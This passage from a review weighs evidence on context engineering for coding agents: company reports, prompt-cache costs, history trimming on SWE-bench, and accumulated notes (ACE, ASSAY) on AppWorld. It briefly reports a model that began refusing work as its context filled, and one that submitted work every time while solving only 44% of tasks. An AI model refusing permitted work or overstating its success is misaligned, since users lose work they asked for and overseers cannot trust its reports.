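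| OpenAI, February 2026 | About 1,500 merged pull requests in five months | One big AGENTS.md crowded out the task and went out of date | Use a short file that points to other documents |
| Cursor, January and April 2026 | 46.9% fewer tokens in runs that called an MCP tool | One model began refusing work as its window filled | Let the agent fetch most context itself |

Cursor's figure is the only one in the table that compares two versions of a system. In *Dynamic context discovery*, Katz describes how Cursor moved the descriptions of MCP tools into folders, gave the agent only the tools' names, and ran the old and new versions side by side with real users. The new version used fewer tokens, and the difference was statistically significant, but Katz doesn't report whether agents completed more tasks. The comparison covers only runs in which the agent called an MCP tool. An agent that sees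 only names may call such tools less often, or for different tasks, so the two groups of runs may not be fully comparable.

Cursor tries to measure quality by tracking how much of an agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed periods, and by having a language model judge from the user's replies whether the user was satisfied. In one such test, using a more expensive model to summarise long conversations made a negligible difference, and Cursor shelved the idea. These measures reflect real work better than a benchmark does, but neither post gives scores that an outsider could check.

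OpenAI's numbers come from a team that built an internal product entirely with Codex, starting from an empty repository in August 2025. OpenAI's *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. The estimate can't be checked against a real comparison, because no second team built the same product by hand. Merged pull requests are also a weak measure of success here, because people didn't have to review them and few checks could block a merge.

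According to Lopopolo, the OpenAI team's large AGENTS.md failed because it left less room in the context for the task and the code, gave everything equal emphasis, and filled up with outdated rules. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs Codex to a folder of documents, which automated checks keep up to date. Controlled tests support the concern about outdated rules more than the concern about length. Xu and Wu found that agents usually obey outdated instructions, but McMillan detected no effect on obedience when the file grew from 25 to 500 lines. OpenAI's original file may have been much longer than 500 lines.

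Lopopolo's more useful observation is that an agent that can read only the repository can't see a decision made in Slack. For such a fact, *q* in the formula for V is zero until someone writes it down in the repository. Lopopolo also cautions that the results depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect them without a similar investment.

The companies disagree about whether to keep an agent's mistakes in its context. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) recommends leaving in failed actions and their error messages because they make the model less likely to repeat the same action. Heule and Katz warn that errors left in the context waste tokens and make later decisions worse. Both could be right if an error message helps with the next few steps but interferes with later ones. SWE-agent's developers saw agents repeat faulty edits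 more often without the details of the failed attempt, but none of these companies published a comparison showing how long an error should stay in the context.

### The price of a timestamp

Long contexts cost money, and they can cost much more if a fact near the beginning changes between steps. The harness resends the whole context at every step, so the provider caches its processing of the context and can reuse that work up to the first change. Ji reports that input to Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens in 2025, or $0.30 if the tokens were cached.

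An agent that makes 50 calls averaging 40,000 input tokens would use two million input tokens in total. These would cost $6 without the cache and little more than $0.60 if nearly all of them came from the cache. Changing a single token prevents reuse of everything after it. If a developer puts the current time, to the second, at the start of the system prompt and updates it at every step, the run costs close to the full $6, even though the timestamp is only a few tokens long.

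The remedy is to add changing facts at the end of the context, as Liu and colleagues' budget tracker and Codex's permission updates do. Ji's advice here follows from how the cache works and what the provider charges, so it needs no experiment.

### Running out of room

It is harder to establish whether long contexts also make agents less accurate. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term "context rot" for a decline in a model's ability to recall information as its context grows, and states that all models show it, some more gradually than others. It suggests this happens partly because the models are transformers, which relate every token to every other, so ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many pairs. Another proposed reason is that models see more short texts than long ones in training. Anthropic gives no figures for how much context rot lowers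 an agent's success rate.

An agent with a long history can also fail because the history fills the context window and the run ends. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two configurations of one harness. The control kept the full history and stopped when it no longer fit. The other configuration shortened old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, keeping less of a result the older it was. It also checked for stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way, and told the agent to try something else.

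| Window, in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history and stall warnings | Solved only with full history | Solved only with the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

With the smallest window, the gain of 29 tasks is about five times its standard error. The same settings also helped three other models. Devstral's total, for example, rose from 22 to 53. On 316 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with a window of 49,152 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 72 tasks, up from 31. With the largest window, the advantage disappeared on both benchmarks.

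This is evidence for managing context rather than adding situational facts. Both versions of the agent started with the same task, files and tools, and the successful one usually saw less text. It did better mainly because it could keep working. With the smallest context window, it took 6,517 turns in total, compared with 3,280 for the control. The stall warnings are the closest to situational context because they describe the agent's own behaviour, but they mostly describe patterns already in its history. Lewis tested the warnings, context shortening and a few command safeguards only together, so their separate effects are unknown.

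The result at 262,144 tokens is weak evidence about context rot. Shortening began only when a prompt reached half the window, or about 131,000 tokens. Few runs can have reached that length, because the agent with shortening sent only 7.2% fewer tokens per turn than the control. The two agents were therefore reading nearly the same text. A test of context rot would shorten the history heavily even when the window had plenty of room left.

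The gain is also larger than a commercial agent would get, because the control stops when its history is full, while products such as Claude Code summarise the history and continue. Lewis built the harness, chose the settings after earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks, and ran each task once per version. When Lewis allowed for similarities between tasks from the same project, the increase in solved tasks remained statistically significant on SWE-Bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified.

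Fan and colleagues independently found the same pattern with four models. Trimming the context helped far more when the window was small. Average success rates were similar across the several methods they compared, which included cutting old results and having the model summarise them. Trimmed runs lasted longer, but agents otherwise behaved much the same. For coding agents, preventing an overflow seems to matter more than which method the harness uses.

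### Notes that agents accumulate

An agent can fill its context with lessons from earlier tasks instead of trimming it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method, ACE, mainly on AppWorld's simulated apps. The same model, in three separate roles, attempts a task, draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and turns them into short entries for a shared set of notes. An entry might be a strategy, a fact about an app, a common mistake or a piece of code. Ordinary software adds the entries and removes near-duplicates.

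Adding entries one at a time keeps a model from losing most of its notes, which can happen when it rewrites all of them at every step. In one case, the model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE's notes from training tasks raised success from 63.7% to 76.2% on AppWorld's standard tasks and from 41.5% to 57.3% on its harder ones. The widely quoted rise from 42.4% to 59.4% averages these two scores with two stricter ones that require success on whole groups of related tasks. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 168 standard and 417 harder tasks, so the gains are about 21 and 66 tasks, far more than noise would explain. A simpler version of ACE, without the separate step for drawing lessons and with only one pass through the training tasks, produced about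 three-quarters of the gain.

The notes mix facts about the apps with advice on using them, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the two separately. ACE also depends on good feedback. On AppWorld, an agent can tell from error messages whether its code ran. On a task of labelling financial terms, the agent had no such signal, and updating its notes as it went lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When the correct answers were available after each question, accuracy rose to 76.7%.

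Zhang and colleagues believe that models work better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant themselves. Anthropic instead recommends using the smallest set of useful tokens. Cost is not a decisive argument against long contexts, because notes that stay the same can be read from the cache. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%.

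### Off-topic notes and lower success

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can ignore notes that don't apply. They gave agents random selections from a library of notes, including each note with a 40% chance, and compared success with and without each note. This comparison applies the formula for V to one note at a time. Many notes appeared to help on some tasks and hurt on others. Their method, ASSAY, uses these estimates of each note's effect to reorganise the library and then hide notes that seem likely to hurt on the current task.

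| AppWorld tasks | No notes | ACE | ASSAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, standard | 61.9% | 67.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.1, harder | 52.5% | 49.9% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, standard | 69.1% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, harder | 47.0% | 63.1% | 69.3% |

ACE's 2.6-point loss with GPT-5.1 amounts to 11 tasks, which is less than one standard error if the runs are independent. ASSAY's 16.5-point lead over ACE on the same tasks is much too large to be chance. In an ablation, most of ASSAY's gain came from hiding notes task by task, which is good evidence that irrelevant notes can lower success. But the comparison with ACE does not isolate this effect, because ASSAY also adds five instructions that the researchers wrote by hand.

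In one example, an agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit a small countertop. With the full library of notes, which included a rule about checking playback on Spotify, it lost track of the size limit. It succeeded when the harness hid that rule and one other. Across the development tasks, the Spotify rule lowered success by an average of 6.7 points. But the estimate for each note rests on only 12 random selections and 15 tasks, so its standard error could be as high as 7.6 points, and the evidence against any one note is much weaker than the evidence that hiding notes helps.

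Irrelevant notes can hurt an agent's performance even if the model reads a long context perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that agents given rules for complicated purchases also followed them on simple tasks, where they didn't apply, and used up their steps. This supports Anthropic's advice to be selective, but it doesn't show that length itself is the problem. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) similarly found that in coding, reusing material from earlier tasks helped only when it was compact and came from the right task. Agents that chose the material themselves gained little and sometimes did worse.

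Jiang and colleagues report a far worse result for ACE. With GPT-5-mini, notes that the agent updated as it worked lowered success from 63.7% to 21.8% on AppWorld's standard tasks and from 42.0% to 7.1% on the harder ones. They include the figures only as a reference point. A drop that large suggests that bad lessons accumulated or that something in the setup was not working, so it is not good evidence of the normal effect of long notes.

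Newer models seem to gain less from notes, partly because they fail less often without them. ASSAY raised GPT-5.4's success rate on the harder tasks from 81.1% to 85.4%, a gain of 4.3 points, compared with 22.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.

### How much weight practitioners' reports deserve

Engineers at these companies see failures that a benchmark would miss. Cursor monitors errors for each tool and model, and Ji's team rebuilt its agent's framework four times while serving many users. These engineers also have to make a product work, so advice that clearly fails in practice should not last long. Their reports are good evidence that a problem exists and that a particular remedy is worth testing.

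Company reports are poor evidence of how much a remedy helps, and Ji warns readers that "None of what we've shared here is universal truth". A team that changes its prompt, tools and model over the same few months can't tell which change mattered. Companies that sell models or agents also have a motive to publish successes and leave out failures, though Cursor's report of a summariser that made no difference and Ji's account of abandoning tools that load on demand are exceptions. Agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it seems because they copy one another. Heule and Katz note that other coding agents have adopted many of Cursor's techniques.

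*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, August 2026) is a review that draws on 100 practitioner records and 164 scholarly works. It links each claim to its evidence and separates 193 recommended practices from 13 ideas that still need research. One of its main findings is that improving one part of a system often doesn't raise the share of tasks completed. This is a reason not to treat Cursor's token savings or the number of pull requests at OpenAI as evidence of a higher success rate. In one set of runs Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks, according to an outside check.

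Fan and colleagues tested practices similar to two that Ji recommends. Manus's agent keeps rewriting a to-do list so that its plan stays near the end of the context. Fan and colleagues' harness added the agent's current plan to the model's input at each turn. This raised success for weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly cut costs by preventing redundant checks. Ji also advises shortening the context only in ways that let the agent recover what was removed, but the retrieval tool in Fan and colleagues' harness did not improve accuracy.
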